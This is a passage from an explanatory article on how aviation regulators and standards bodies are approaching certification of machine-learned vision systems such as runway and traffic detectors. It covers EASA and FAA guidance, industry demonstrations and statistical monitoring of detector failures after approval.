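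The second proposal will probably matter more for a runway detector because it will apply the general requirements to specific areas such as aircraft design. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal. EASA lists all related certification specifications among the texts it intends to amend, so the work may eventually change much more than AI-specific documents.

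Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to operations where the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). This addresses the kind of pilotless flight that Issue 02 left out. But Issue 03 is a consultation draft, so an applicant can't treat it as permission to install such a system.

The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE would cover more of the development process. It sets requirements for performance, data quality and process. Manufacturers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C, and it leaves out information security and human factors. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second for March 2026. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

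The standard would have no legal force by itself, but authorities often accept such documents as a way to comply with their rules. EASA plans to draw on this committee's work as it completes its own guidance.

The FAA is further behind in publishing rules specific to learned components. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both agencies as still developing guidance in July 2026. The FAA has studied how to measure whether training data cover a component's operating range. Durand and colleagues reported in 2023 that the method worked only for a single neuron without an activation function, which amounts to fitting a straight line or plane to data. It would need much more development before it could assess a runway detector.

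Meanwhile, the FAA's general safety rule still applies to large aeroplanes, whether or not the agency has separate guidance for neural networks.

### Vision systems on the way to approval

Traffic detection is one of the more promising early uses of learned vision. O'Connor's *Avidyne, Daedalean To Develop AI-Based Avionics Vision Systems* described PilotEye, a planned system that would scan for other aircraft, hazards and emergency landing sites. Avidyne, an avionics manufacturer, presented it as a "second set of eyes" for pilots. Daedalean would supply the neural networks, and Avidyne would contribute the hardware and its certification experience.

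Using a camera to warn pilots of other aircraft is much easier to justify than using one to guide an aircraft through fog, because the pilots may still see an aircraft that the camera misses. That protection weakens if they come to trust the system and look outside less, so the assessment has to consider how pilots behave with it installed. False warnings matter too, because pilots may look in the wrong direction or turn unnecessarily.

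Daedalean's visual traffic detection was also the example in its second joint project with EASA. The work helped develop the assurance process, but Cima and colleagues state that it creates no expectation of future approval. Similarly, the landing guidance and automatic taxiing systems in EASA's concept paper are demonstrations, and their developers have only partially applied EASA's guidance.

Durand and colleagues said in 2023 that Xwing was using its method to support FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their published worked example missed its target over the full range of distances and would not be enough to certify an aircraft.

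Regulators and developers have worked through several realistic examples, but a worked example is much weaker evidence than an approved product with a service record. In its September 2026 summary, EASA describes aviation uses of AI as "already being explored". The recent results it lists are guidance, proposed rules and research, not approved airborne vision systems. The list is not a complete register of approvals, though.

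### Monitoring after approval

Evidence collection would continue after approval. EASA asks applicants to decide in advance which data the aircraft will record, what values are acceptable, how long each evaluation period lasts and when results require action. This monitoring could become part of the mandatory maintenance checks set during certification.

Suppose a fleet flies 30,000 approaches a year with a detector that is allowed to fail on one in 10,000. If the detector just meets its target, the airline should expect about three failures a year. It might decide to investigate if the count reaches seven in a year. A detector exactly at the limit would then trigger an investigation in about 3% of years, and one that failed three times as often would do so in 79%.

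The same fleet would provide much less evidence about a target of 10⁻⁵. At that rate it would average only 0.3 failures a year, so its operator might investigate after two in a year. That rule would give a false alarm in about 4% of years but catch a threefold increase in the failure rate in only 23%. Pooling several airlines' records would help, provided they use the same version of the detector and someone reliably notices its failures.

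EASA also wants operators to check whether the assumptions behind the original assessment still hold, including the mix of conditions in service. A change in that mix is much easier to detect than a change in performance, which shows only after enough failures have accumulated. If the test assumed low sun on 1% of approaches, the fleet should record about 25 low-sun approaches in a typical month of 2,500. A month with 75 would be a clear warning. The airline could then recalculate the failure probability for the new mix, or restrict the detector's use until it had more test data.

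Operators could check a camera-based traffic detector against the position reports that many aircraft transmit by radio. If an aircraft reports its position but the camera doesn't detect it, that may be a missed detection, provided the aircraft was close enough and not hidden by cloud. Ordinary flights could therefore provide many labelled tests. But the comparison would exclude gliders, balloons and older aircraft that transmit no position, which are the traffic pilots most need a camera to detect.
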